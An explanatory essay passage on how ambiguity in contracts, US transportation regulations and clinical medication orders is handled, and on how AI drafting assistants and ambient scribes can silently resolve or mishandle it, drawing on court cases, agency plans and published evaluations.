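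| States its assumption, and the lawyer shares it with the seller | The same clause, after the seller has seen the assumption | The seller has little room to claim another understanding |
| Asks, or offers alternatives that both sides consider | The reading they chose | There is little left to dispute |
| Leaves a blank that nobody fills | No payment date | The court supplies a default |
| Keeps "30 days after delivery" | The ambiguous term | The court may consider outside evidence or read the term against the buyer |

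The assistant should ask the buyer's lawyer before drafting the clause, and put the alternatives in brackets if the client hasn't replied when the first draft is due. This fits what legal professionals said they wanted in *LawFlow* (Das, Le and colleagues, 2025), which recorded law students drafting company agreements. The professionals preferred AI that finds blind spots and suggests alternatives over AI that does the whole job. Their preference doesn't show that such AI leads to better contracts.

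Das and colleagues also found that the students went back to earlier steps when they learned something new, while models tended to work straight through. If the client called three days later and chose to pay in quarters, an assistant on this contract would need to go back to both the payment clause and the interest clause.

A final check for errors may catch a mismatch between those two clauses. *Thomson* describes ContractScrub, a test in which models search 44 contracts for drafting errors left before signing. It judges each contract by its own conventions. A clause with one final payment could pass that check even if the companies had agreed on four, so someone still has to compare the clause with the deal. The lawyer can make that easier by adding a schedule of the four deliveries, with the amount due after each, and sending it to both companies before they sign.

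## Ambiguity in regulations

An official who drafts a regulation has less freedom to resolve an ambiguity than the parties to a supply contract. A buyer and seller can agree between themselves what "30 days after delivery" means, and they don't owe anyone an explanation. A regulation binds importers, dealers and drivers who never saw the draft, and the power to bind them comes from a statute. Choosing between two readings of that statute is therefore a public decision, and the agency must follow legal rules in making it.

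In the United States, most of these duties come from the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency generally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, and issue a final rule with a detailed legal and policy justification, as Ascher (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*. People can then ask a court whether the statute authorizes the rule and whether the rule is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a rule is arbitrary or capricious if, among other things, the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The Transportation Department, which lost the case, had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without considering whether to require airbags alone.

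The agency must also give its reasons when it acts. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, quote the rule that an agency's grounds must be "clearly disclosed and adequately sustained". Government lawyers usually can't defend a regulation with a better reason they came up with after someone sued.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

For forty years under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The case was about whether a "stationary source" of air pollution meant a whole factory or each piece of equipment inside it. The Environmental Protection Agency had switched to the whole-factory reading, and the Supreme Court upheld the change.

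The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether herring boat owners had to pay for government observers on board. Judges now decide for themselves which reading of a statute is best. They can give weight to an agency's view, particularly if it is careful and consistent, but they no longer defer to the agency just because the statute is ambiguous.

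An agency still has discretion where Congress granted it, either expressly or through a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. The difference between ambiguity and vagueness therefore has legal consequences. A court will choose between two distinct meanings of "new vehicles", but the Secretary chooses which vehicles are covered if the statute says "such vehicles as the Secretary considers appropriate". Many statutory phrases don't fit neatly into either category, and lawyers will argue about which kind they have.

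Before 2024, a rule could survive in court if it rested on any reasonable reading of the statute. Now a reasonable reading fails if the court considers another one better. An assistant that finds two readings should therefore tell the official whether the statute seems to leave the choice to the department. If it does, the official can choose between them on policy grounds; otherwise, the official has to predict which one a court would consider better.

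Above the Law's *Trump Admin Plans To Let AI Write Transportation Regulations* concludes, more optimistically, that agencies need clearer rules now that judges don't defer to them, and that AI could help write those rules. Clearer wording would help people follow a rule, but it can't resolve an ambiguity in the statute. For example, a regulatory definition that plainly includes used imports is invalid if a court decides that the statute's term "new vehicles" excludes them.

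### How a definition becomes a policy

Suppose an official asks an assistant to draft a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on "new vehicles", a term from an invented statute. The assistant defines the term as "a vehicle not previously registered in the United States". This is sensible in some ways, because registration is easy to check. But the definition also covers three-year-old imports, so their dealers would have to fit the brakes to cars that are already built.

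Suppose 400,000 cars a year come from the factory and the brakes add $200 to each, while 40,000 are used imports that cost $1,500 each to convert:

| Definition in the draft | Used imports | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| "not previously owned by a consumer" | Excluded | $80 million |
| "not previously registered in the United States" | Included | $140 million |
| No definition | Undecided | $80 million or $140 million |

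These figures are invented, but they fall on either side of a real $100 million threshold. The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) requires an additional public notice, either before the main proposal or as a supplement to it, for a rule that costs the economy at least $100 million a year. The assistant's definition would therefore change the procedure as well as the policy, and an official who had estimated the cost for factory cars only wouldn't know this.

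The assistant will probably also draft the preamble, the published explanation of the rule. It will write about factory cars because the official's instructions and evidence were about them, so importers may not notice in time to comment that the definition also covers used cars. If one does notice and asks why, the staff will have to work out a reason for something they never decided.

An importer who sued could argue that the department had ignored an important aspect of the problem. The government might answer that the statute covers used imports. If the court found that the statute requires the department to include them, the missing explanation might not matter much. But if the statute only allows the department to include them, the government's answer wouldn't explain why the department did.

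The narrower definition could also cause harm, but it would probably draw less protest. Importers would have no reason to object to a rule that exempted them, and a driver hit by an imported car without the brakes would be unlikely to learn that the exemption came from a definition nobody had discussed.

### The Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Transportation Department was planning to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration in December, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80–90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later told colleagues that a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes, and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. The department had already used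 AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

At the demonstration, the presenter asked for a topic, typed a few keywords, and got a document that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to be missing the text for the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the operative text, where a definition of "new vehicles" would go. Another employee remembered the presenter calling most of the preamble "word salad", although courts look there for the agency's reasons.

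The department has since made its formal procedures more demanding. The April 2026 rule, which took effect in May, reinstates requirements that the department had repealed in 2021 and adds a duty to publish material information it relies on, such as complaints from the public. The department expects these procedures to cause little delay and to improve its rules, which is in some tension with the "good enough" standard. The new duty also seems a poor fit for an assistant's draft, since the department explains it in terms of complaints and other outside information.

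AI is also spreading through other parts of rulemaking. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Transportation Department uses AI agents to sort public comments and detect their sentiment, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to judge whether each comment supports a proposal. The Treasury has reported a tool that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. The Center for Progressive Reform reports that the housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have used another tool, SweetREX.

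Supporters mainly argue that AI drafting is faster. Complex rules can take years, and delays leave outdated rules in force. Some of the work is tedious. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalls that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand. The Transportation Department has also lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. The smaller staff is a reason to automate drafting, but it also leaves fewer people to notice that a definition covers used imports.

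The saving depends on how much time people spend checking. Ascher and Lewis cite a 2025 proposal by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, that allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-drafted proposal to remove a regulation. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about 3,000 words in that time. Final rules are often hundreds of pages long.

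Critics think this could lead courts to strike down agencies' rules. Ascher and Lewis, of the policy group Governing for Impact, argue that officials who rubber-stamp a model's output have not considered the matter or reached their own reasons, as the law requires. Ascher acknowledges that the courts haven't tested these arguments. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which has very different politics and campaigns for less regulation, shares some of this concern. It warns that an agency is usually stuck with the reasoning it publishes, so a court could strike down a rule over an error that would have been easy to fix.

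Another objection is that nobody can explain how a model reached its output. This is a serious problem when the output serves as evidence. If an agency uses a model to count comments and finds that most oppose a rule, it has to show that the count is reliable. The problem is less serious for a definition, because an official can give reasons for excluding used imports without knowing how the model came to suggest it, as long as the official knows that there was a choice.

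Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, takes a more moderate position and compares models to capable junior staff. He would let them research, draft, and argue against a proposal, as long as officials have time to review the work and can see the prompts behind it. He also advises agencies not to use a model when checking its answer takes as much effort as producing it.

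That advice supports showing ambiguities to the official. An official can check in a minute whether a definition covers used imports once someone has raised the question, but checking a two-hundred-page draft for every question that nobody raised could take as long as writing it.

### Undisclosed use and missing records

To challenge a rule because a model wrote it, someone has to know that a model wrote it. The administrative law professor Bridget Dooling argues that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rules and that readers can't reliably detect it, in a paper abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). The presumption of regularity is the courts' habit of assuming that officials did their jobs properly unless someone shows otherwise. The public has never known which employees or contractors wrote a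 given passage. Dooling thinks this was tolerable while people could assume that the agency controlled the writing, and that AI removes the basis for that assumption.

Some groups have sued for the information. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the Democracy Forward Foundation sued four federal bodies in October 2025, alleging that they had failed to respond to requests for records on AI in rulemaking. Ascher suggests that people also ask about AI in their comments on proposed rules.

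The records may not exist, though. Under guidance the National Archives issued in August 2026, an agency's use of AI does not automatically create a federal record, and there is no single approach to deciding what to keep (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). An agency may also be unable to get information from its supplier. The usual purchasing rules for commercial products are a poor way to make a company reveal how it trained a model, according to a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment.

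Disclosing AI use would help courts and researchers, but an importer couldn't learn how a rule treats used cars from a notice that "the Department used AI to prepare this rule." An official working without AI can also adopt a definition without noticing what it covers. It would be more useful to publish the readings the department considered and its reason for choosing one, whether an official or the assistant found them. The department could also keep the assistant's flag and the official's answer in its own files, to show that a person made the decision and when.

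### Does a model's choice do harm in itself?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues would object to the assistant's definition even if a court upheld it. They divide the harm from ambiguity collapse into three levels, all of which appear in the vehicle example.

Process harms are losses to the people who would otherwise have worked out the meaning. If the assistant had raised the question, officials might have argued about road safety and the price of cheap cars. Instead, the power to decide moved from officials, who answer to the public, to a model and the company that trained it. Staff who never argue about such questions may also get worse at answering them.

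Output harms distort what the official sees. The draft gives one definition without mentioning the alternatives or borderline cases, such as a dealer's demonstration car. It can also present a value judgment as a technical detail, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call "normative smuggling". For example, the wording "not previously registered" makes buyers of cheap imports pay for the brakes, although it sounds like a point about paperwork.

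Ecosystem harms build up over many documents. Other agencies may copy the definition until it becomes hard to change. If agencies all use the same model, they may independently adopt the same reading. An open-ended phrase can let people with different aims support the same law, but it may stop doing so once a model gives it a precise meaning.

In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". A book like the Bible is a borderline case under that law, but a "yes" or "no" answer doesn't show that.

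Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that models must often choose one reading, and they consider the choice worrying only if it leads to one of the harms they list. But the list is so broad that almost any silent choice could qualify. They give examples of the harms but don't measure how common or serious they are.

They also have to explain why a model's choice is worse than a person's, since officials settle ambiguities every day. They give three reasons: models settle them on an enormous scale, people tend to treat the answers as final, and human institutions have procedures through which others can see and contest a decision. The third reason is weaker for regulations, because an agency can put a model's reading through such a procedure. If the department publishes the definition, names the alternative and asks for comments, importers can contest it as they would any other. The theory is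 therefore a stronger argument against hiding the choice than against letting a model suggest one. Publication wouldn't solve the problem of uniformity, however, because ten agencies could each explain the same reading without anyone noticing that they had all got it from one model.

### Using models to search laws for ambiguity

The same technology can look for ambiguities before a rule takes effect. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) used Llama 3.3 to search the 20 laws that Greek members of parliament cited most often in 2025. It flagged 312 passages. For comparison, a simple program that searched for 47 vague phrases and 12 signs that a law leaves details to a minister found 214.

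| Type of problem | Share of the model's flags | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Vague terms, such as "appropriate measures" | 45% | 140 |
| Details left to a later ministerial decision | 25% | 78 |
| Circular references | 18% | 56 |
| Contradictory clauses | 12% | 37 |

The model raised 98 more flags than the simple program, close to the total of about 93 in the last two rows, which the program wasn't designed to find. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute most of the difference to those two types, but they also have the least confidence in them. For example, they expect the model to mistake an ordinary delayed start date for a contradiction. The extra flags may be the model's main contribution or its main source of error, and no legal expert has yet checked them. When the researchers repeated the search three times on five of the laws, the share of each type varied by no more than three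 percentage points, but a model can make the same mistake each time.

The first two types account for 70% of the flags, and neither is ambiguity in the narrow sense. A parliament may deliberately write "reasonable" or leave details to a minister. None of the four types really fits a phrase like "new vehicles", which looks ordinary but has two distinct meanings.

Testing specific cases might find more of these. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy, because their wording may be at fault. An official could test a draft definition on a factory car, a demonstration car, a used import and a car rebuilt from parts. Like other checks that rely on paraphrases, this one fails if every paraphrase contains the same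 reading.

### Turning rules into code

Some governments write certain rules as computer programs alongside the legal text, an approach known as "rules as code". A program can't apply the phrase "new vehicle" without a field to check, such as the date of first registration. The programmer can't finish without deciding whether that means the first registration anywhere or the first in the country, an ambiguity that a reader of the statute might miss.

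Even simple rules require many such decisions. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay and colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed limits for a real commute and a record of the car's speed, and asked each to write a program that issued tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Although the limits were numbers, with no vague wording to interpret, the programmers still had to decide how far above the limit a driver could go and whether ten minutes of speeding was one offense or hundreds.

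Someone has to make these choices when a regulation is turned into code, but they can do so without telling anyone. A programmer can pick "first registration in the country" as silently as a drafting assistant can, and fewer people will read the program than the regulation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research by Blank and Osofsky on the US tax agency's online assistant, which asks people fixed questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". Taxpayers with unusual circumstances may rely on the answer and later learn that the courts disagree with it.

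The benefit therefore comes from writing the code while the rule is still a draft, and from sending each choice back to the officials responsible. A drafting assistant could do this with little effort by trying to write the program and listing every point where it had to assume something. The program can leave some of these points open. It can refer a rebuilt car to an inspector, just as a regulation can leave the case to someone's judgment.

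Being explicit can also create political difficulties. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite Coyle and Weller's argument that machine learning forces policymakers to state objectives they had left vague, which exposes trade-offs and can make a consensus harder to maintain. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the vagueness allowed a useful compromise or hid from one group that it would be worse off.

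### Keeping the statute's wording

Sometimes the official should keep the phrase as it is, much as the parties to a contract may keep "reasonable efforts". If the statute also requires manufacturers to warn owners of a defect "within a reasonable time", a 30-day limit would be too long for failing brakes and perhaps needlessly short for a faulty radio. Open wording also makes sense when the department lacks the evidence to set a number or expects the technology to change.

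The case for leaving "new vehicles" undefined is weaker. Dealers need to know whether the rule applies before they buy cars abroad, and inspectors at two ports might give different answers. Leaving the term undefined also wouldn't preserve much freedom for the department, because after *Loper Bright* a court will decide what the statute means unless Congress left that choice to the department. Copying the statute's words into the regulation doesn't help either, because in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006) the Supreme Court refused to defer to the government's reading of a regulation that did little more than repeat the statute.

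Postponing a decision also carries a risk that nobody will make it. One of the Greek laws left the details of an article to a ministerial decision due within six months, and the government had not published the decision when Antonakaki and Ioannidis did their analysis.

An assistant can present these considerations in a short note to the official:

> The statute does not define "new vehicles". The term could cover only cars with no previous owner, or also used cars registered here for the first time. The second reading would add about 40,000 imports a year, which the cost estimate leaves out. I have not found a provision that gives the Department this choice. Clause 2 is blank until you decide.

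If the official decides to postpone the question, they should add a sentence to the preamble telling the public that the rule does not settle whether used imports are new vehicles and inviting comments. Importers could then send the department their costs and safety records before it decides.

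## Ambiguity in clinical orders

A department that can't settle what "new vehicles" means can publish the question and wait for comments, but a clinician can't leave an order open like that, because a nurse or pharmacist may act on it within the hour and has to give the patient something definite. Hospitals and pharmacies therefore treat an unclear order as a defect to be fixed before anyone carries it out. But they designed their safeguards for orders that people write, and those safeguards can fail when an AI assistant turns an unclear instruction into an order that looks complete.

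### What a complete order contains

A medication order needs the drug, the dose with its unit, the route (such as by mouth or into a vein) and the frequency. For some drugs, including metoprolol, it also needs the form. A laboratory order has to name the exact test, because "blood work" could mean dozens of tests. An imaging order needs the type of scan and the part of the body, including the side, and a follow-up order needs a time and a clinician or specialty.

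*Redesigning Medication Management in the Emergency Department* includes two pharmacists' notes about unclear orders. One asked a doctor to add a frequency to an underspecified order for 12.5 mg of hydrochlorothiazide, a blood-pressure drug. The other asked for a new order for quetiapine, an antipsychotic, because the pharmacist couldn't tell whether the handwritten dose was 150 mg or 250 mg.

"Restart her metoprolol 50" leaves out the unit, route, form and frequency. Ward staff can infer the unit and route, because patients normally take metoprolol as tablets measured in milligrams. The form and frequency remain unclear, but knowing one is normally enough to determine the other.

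### Safeguards that predate AI

Hospitals ban abbreviations that people often misread. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has a "do not use" list that includes "QD" (every day) and "QOD" (every other day), because readers confuse them, and "U" for units, which can look like a zero. The list also bans trailing zeros, because readers can mistake "5.0 mg" for "50 mg" if the decimal point is faint. The list doesn't help with the metoprolol order, which contains no abbreviations.

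When a nurse takes an order by phone, she writes it down and reads it back, and the prescriber confirms it. This catches mishearing, such as "fifteen" for "fifty", but it catches a misunderstanding only if the nurse reads back the full order as she understands it. "Metoprolol 50" will sound right to the prescriber whether the nurse means the immediate-release or the extended-release form. If she reads back "immediate-release metoprolol, 50 milligrams by mouth, twice a day", the prescriber can correct any detail that is wrong.

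Ordering software can refuse an order until the prescriber fills in certain fields. In *The Impact of an Electronic Prescribing Template with Decision Support*, some prescriptions for infusions for people dying at home gave no dose, and patients waited while nurses contacted the prescriber. After the service introduced an electronic template, every prescription had a dose. Fields can also cause confusion. According to *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists*, some menus forced prescribers to choose directions they didn't intend, so they typed what they meant into a notes box. The pharmacist then received conflicting directions or missed the note.

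The last safeguard is the pharmacist's call to the prescriber. *Impact of Illegible Prescriptions on Dispensing Practice*, a South African study, states that pharmacy staff must check with the prescriber and never guess.

Required fields and pharmacists' calls both depend on a visible gap. The prescriber has to fill in an empty field, and the pharmacist calls when the frequency is missing. If a prescriber says "restart her metoprolol 50" and the assistant fills in "slow-release, once a day", no field is empty and the pharmacist has no reason to call. Fewer clarification calls after a hospital installs an assistant could therefore mean either that orders are clearer or that errors are harder to see.

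### How often orders need clarifying

Pharmacists query only a small share of prescriptions. *Impact of Early Electronic Prescribing on Pharmacists’ Clarification Calls* counted calls at four pharmacies in Newfoundland around 2011, and *Assessment of ePrescription quality* counted contacts at three mail-order pharmacies in 2006:

| New prescriptions | Number | Share needing clarification |
|---|---|---|
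| Newfoundland, handwritten | 12,089 | 1.33% |
| Newfoundland, electronic | 5,953 | 0.66% |
| Mail-order, not electronic | 6,833 | 1.2% |
| Mail-order, electronic | 7,532 | 2.0% |

Electronic prescriptions needed half as many calls in one study and considerably more in the other, mainly because of problems with dosage and directions. Software evidently doesn't guarantee a clear order, and the design of its fields probably matters a good deal. Both studies are old, but more recent hospital figures are similar. *Benchmarking hospital clinical pharmacy practice using standardised key performance indicators (KPIs)* reports 33 unclear or incomplete dosing instructions on 2,144 prescription sheets, or about 1.5 per 100 sheets.

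The Newfoundland calls took 9.1 minutes on average. Spread over all 18,042 prescriptions, that is about six seconds per prescription, which makes "never guess" a practical rule. A poor detector would make it impractical. If pharmacists called about half of all clear prescriptions, the rate at which some models flag clear text, the calls would take more than four minutes per prescription.

These counts include only the orders that a pharmacist noticed were unclear. Someone who confidently misreads an order doesn't call to check it, and those cases probably do the most harm. The studies therefore show fairly well how much work unclear orders cause, but they are a poor guide to how many patients are injured.

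### From a conversation to a list of orders

An ambient assistant, also called an AI scribe, records and transcribes a consultation, then drafts the clinical note. Some systems also propose orders. They have to find the passages that might contain an order, match each to an entry in the hospital's catalogue, fill in the details and present the result for a signature.

*JEDA* (Singh, Saikia et al., 2025) describes how a system built at Oracle, which sells hospital record software, matches conversation to orders. A language model first reviewed past consultations and the orders clinicians had signed. For each order, it picked out the supporting passage and wrote a plain command and a short reason. A smaller model then learned from about 320,000 such examples to represent passages and orders as lists of numbers, with each passage close to its order. During a consultation, the system takes the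 latest stretch of conversation and retrieves the nearest orders. It can therefore respond to "order a chest X-ray" and to "the cough worsened overnight, we should check for pneumonia".

A clinician's words can closely match an order even if the clinician hasn't decided to place it. "We should check for pneumonia" could be an instruction, a thought spoken aloud, or a plan for next week if the cough persists. Both forms of metoprolol presumably match "restart her metoprolol 50" about equally well, so the system might rank one first for some trivial reason. The clinician is better off seeing both than only the top result.

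### The MEDIQA-OE results

*Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that is the main public test of this task. Medically trained annotators read transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients, many of them staged, and wrote down the orders as a doctor would enter them. The test set had 100 visits with 255 orders for drugs, laboratory tests, imaging and follow-up. For each order, a system had to give a description, the type, the doctor's reason and the transcript lines that supported it.

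Even deciding what counts as an order involves interpretation. In one transcript, the doctor says "let's continue with omeprazole, 20 milligrams a day". This gives the drug, dose and frequency, but the correct answer is to list nothing, because the doctor hasn't explicitly renewed the prescription. That is sensible if the patient has enough tablets at home, but if she has run out, she won't get the new prescription she needs.

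Here are four of the six ranked entries and one of the organizers' own baselines:

| System | Match score | Description | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, detailed instructions | 81.8 | 66.8 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed plan | 76.4 | 64.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, two examples | 73.4 | 58.0 | 35.6 |
| Llama 4, one example | 55.5 | 39.1 | 19.8 |
| Baseline: GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63.6 | 39.5 | 20.4 |

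The match score reflects both missed and invented orders. A system that finds 80 of 100 real orders and invents 20 others scores 80. The description score measures how many words the two versions share, which is a weak test of safety. "Metoprolol slow release 50 mg once a day" and "metoprolol quick release 50 mg twice a day" share six of their eight words, so a system that doubled the patient's daily dose would score 75% for that description.

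All these models are several generations old, but newer ones don't necessarily do better. With a simple prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 70.1 on the same match measure, well below the winning entry. The winners had given GPT-4 detailed rules and examples for each type of order. Some of those rules probably explained conventions like the one about omeprazole, which a model can't work out from medical knowledge alone. A hospital would likewise have to tell its assistant what its doctors mean by "continue".

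In *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-OE 2025*, Karim and Uzuner (2025) examined the mistakes made by their own Llama 4 entry. The system often found the right action but lost the detail. When a doctor wanted a white blood cell count in two to three weeks, it proposed "complete blood work". In another attempt, it interpreted "two to three weeks" as a follow-up visit. It also invented an email follow-up for a patient who had only drug orders.

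The reported percentages imply that the system proposed about 425 orders for visits that contained 255. Given the match score, fewer than half of its proposals corresponded to a real order, partly because it sometimes split one order into several. About 11% of the proposals didn't point to any line in the transcript, so a clinician would have had nothing to check them against.

### Errors in clinics

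AI scribes also make mistakes about treatment plans in real consultations. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a scribe that 31 physicians tried out at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. Physicians in the group rated 356 of its draft notes and found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and real remarks that the scribe had misused or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. About two-thirds of the notes had no problems, but 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

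Several of the errors involved possible orders. One note said to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan, and another contained the wrong dose of a drug. A third said a patient should stay on her current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, when she shouldn't. Some errors look like misreadings of an ambiguous phrase. For example, a doctor wanted a blood test one week before the next appointment, and the note said to get it in one week.

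Physicians made no edits to 15% of the notes for which the vendor had data. Many notes had no errors, so this wasn't necessarily careless, but Taylor and colleagues couldn't say whether the unedited notes were the correct ones. The raters were also volunteers who judged drafts of their own visits.

Two commercial scribes did worse in a simulation described in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025). Residents read out scripts based on 11 real visits, and 31 of the 44 resulting notes contained errors. Of the 127 errors, 88 were omissions, such as leaving out which ear a finding was in. Failing to propose an order is also an omission. Biro and colleagues think omissions are the hardest errors to catch, because the clinician has to remember what is missing, perhaps after seeing several more patients.

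### Asking the clinician

If the conversation doesn't contain the answer, the assistant can ask. Cohen, Shah and colleagues tested a method called Draft, Ask, Update in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026). The assistant writes a draft, asks one question of up to 20 words, gets an answer of up to five words and revises the draft. It repeats this until it reaches a limit or decides it has nothing useful to ask.

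Cohen and colleagues first looked at what goes missing. They took 3,000 recordings of real primary-care visits in the United States, had a model draft a note from each, and compared the drafts with the notes in the patients' records. A model then sorted the missing facts by cause:

| Why the draft lacked the fact | Share | Who or what could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| It was only in the patient's chart | 32.9% | Access to the chart |
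| The clinician saw or measured it but didn't say it aloud | 32.0% | The clinician |
| It was in the transcript, but the model left it out | 14.9% | A better draft |
| The speakers took it for granted or referred to it vaguely | 11.2% | The clinician |
| Other | 5.6% | – |
| The clinician used everyday words for a specific item | 2.6% | The clinician |
| The software misheard it | 0.8% | The clinician |

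A short answer from the clinician could therefore supply about 47% of the missing facts. Cohen and colleagues list doses among the facts found only in the chart, so an assistant that can read the chart should look there before asking the clinician.

Asking questions added little to the notes. Without questions, the drafts contained 46.9% of the facts in the real notes, and with up to five questions they contained 48.8%. The assistant may have stopped asking too early. Over three runs with limits of one, three and five questions, it asked 9,088 questions about notes, or roughly one per visit in each run. Its instructions told it to stop if the draft already covered the transcript, but most of the facts that only the clinician could supply had never been said aloud, so comparing the draft with the transcript wouldn't reveal them. Scores for billing codes improved much more, from 31.4 to 44.3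 on a 100-point scale.

Cohen and colleagues couldn't test orders on the real visits, so they used the 100 MEDIQA-OE transcripts. They also made damaged versions, with changes to about a fifth of the content. In one version, vague references replaced details, so that "metformin 500 mg" twice a day became "same as last time". In another, everyday words replaced medical ones, so that "order a lipid panel" became "run some bloodwork". These are the match scores by the number of questions allowed:

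| Transcript | None | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Misheard words | 67.4 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Missing passages | 51.7 | 59.8 | 65.5 | 65.9 |
| Vague references | 54.9 | 60.7 | 67.6 | 69.1 |
| Everyday words | 52.9 | 60.9 | 64.9 | 65.2 |
| Unspoken physical details | 70.6 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 69.7 |

Asking questions helped a great deal when the transcript had visible gaps, and most of the benefit came from the first three questions. In one damaged transcript, the assistant started with two orders. It recovered a blood test, a follow-up visit and an increase in the patient's metformin with its first three questions, and the next two added nothing.

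On the original transcripts, asking questions slightly lowered the score. The drop may be noise, because the same system scored only 76.4 even when it was given the reference orders. Questions did almost nothing to fix misheard words, perhaps because an order with the wrong drug name can still look complete. For example, the software might write "lorazepam", a sedative, when the doctor said "losartan", a blood-pressure drug.

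Some questions made the output worse. Of the 21,309 questions the assistant asked about notes and codes from the real visits, 1,834 (9%) led to a revision that lowered the score. This count did not include orders. In 39% of the harmful cases, the assistant had asked about something already settled, and in 23% it had asked for more detail than the visit supported. In 40%, the answer contained nothing new, but the assistant rewrote the draft anyway. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an assistant should not reopen settled points or change the draft after an answer that adds nothing new. For orders, a safer design would let an answer about one drug change only that drug's line.

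The results probably overstate what would happen on a ward. A model that could see the correct orders stood in for the clinician and answered every question immediately. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, also wrote the drafts and the questions and judged the notes, and no person checked its judgments. Amazon funded the study and employed all its authors.

The study's checklist for a complete order would also miss the ambiguity in the metoprolol order. It requires a drug, a dose and a frequency or route, so "metoprolol 50 mg daily" would pass without specifying which form of the drug to give. The assistant did have one feature worth copying, a simple program that searched each proposed order for vague phrases and missing numbers and passed the results to the model, so catching gaps didn't depend on the model alone. A hospital could add a rule to that program for drugs that come in more than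 one form.

### Declining when the chart conflicts

Checking the chart won't always resolve an ambiguity, because charts sometimes contradict themselves. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, tested how models handle this. American hospitals send details of heart procedures to a national registry, and trained staff called abstractors answer its questions from patients' records. Matheson and colleagues gave two Claude models the same job, using 232 registry questions and the records of 25 patients, and told them to answer when confident and to decline when not.

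Before the test, the abstractors had sorted the questions by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning each involved. These are the results for the 157 questions with at least 20 answers:

| Type of question | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient had a drug or an event occurred | 62 | 96.1% |
| Whether the patient has a condition | 41 | 94.9% |
| Names and other administrative details | 18 | 93.7% |
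| Measurements | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% |
| Timing of events | 4 | 62.0% |

The models declined 43 of 4,214 times, or 1%, and gave nine or ten wrong answers for each refusal. Even on the hardest type of question, they declined only 4.9% of the time.

The 62% is fragile because it rests on only four questions. Accuracy on one of them, the patient's time of arrival, was 20%, and the other three average 76%, about the same as clinical interpretation. The fall from 96% to about 77% is better supported. Many of these questions were also hard but not ambiguous, in that they had only one reasonable answer. Two abstractors working independently agreed about 98% of the time, although nobody recorded their agreement on the hardest questions separately. The arrival time was difficult because ambulance staff, the triage nurse and the ward may each have written down a different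 time.

Filling in a registry is less risky than ordering treatment, because a wrong entry rarely hurts the patient. Two of the four authors work for Carta Healthcare, which ran the study, and the other two advise the company. Still, a chart that lists two forms of metoprolol poses a similar problem, because several sources disagree and the model is expected to flag the disagreement. The study gives hospitals good reason not to rely on an instruction such as "decline if unsure" to hold back a doubtful order.

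### The cost of waiting

A fixed rule that blocks doubtful orders has its own dangers. Doctors at the University of Pennsylvania tested one on orders that combined the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, because the two drugs can cause bleeding when taken together. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, they assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either the usual procedure or a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician took a deliberately inconvenient step to confirm it.

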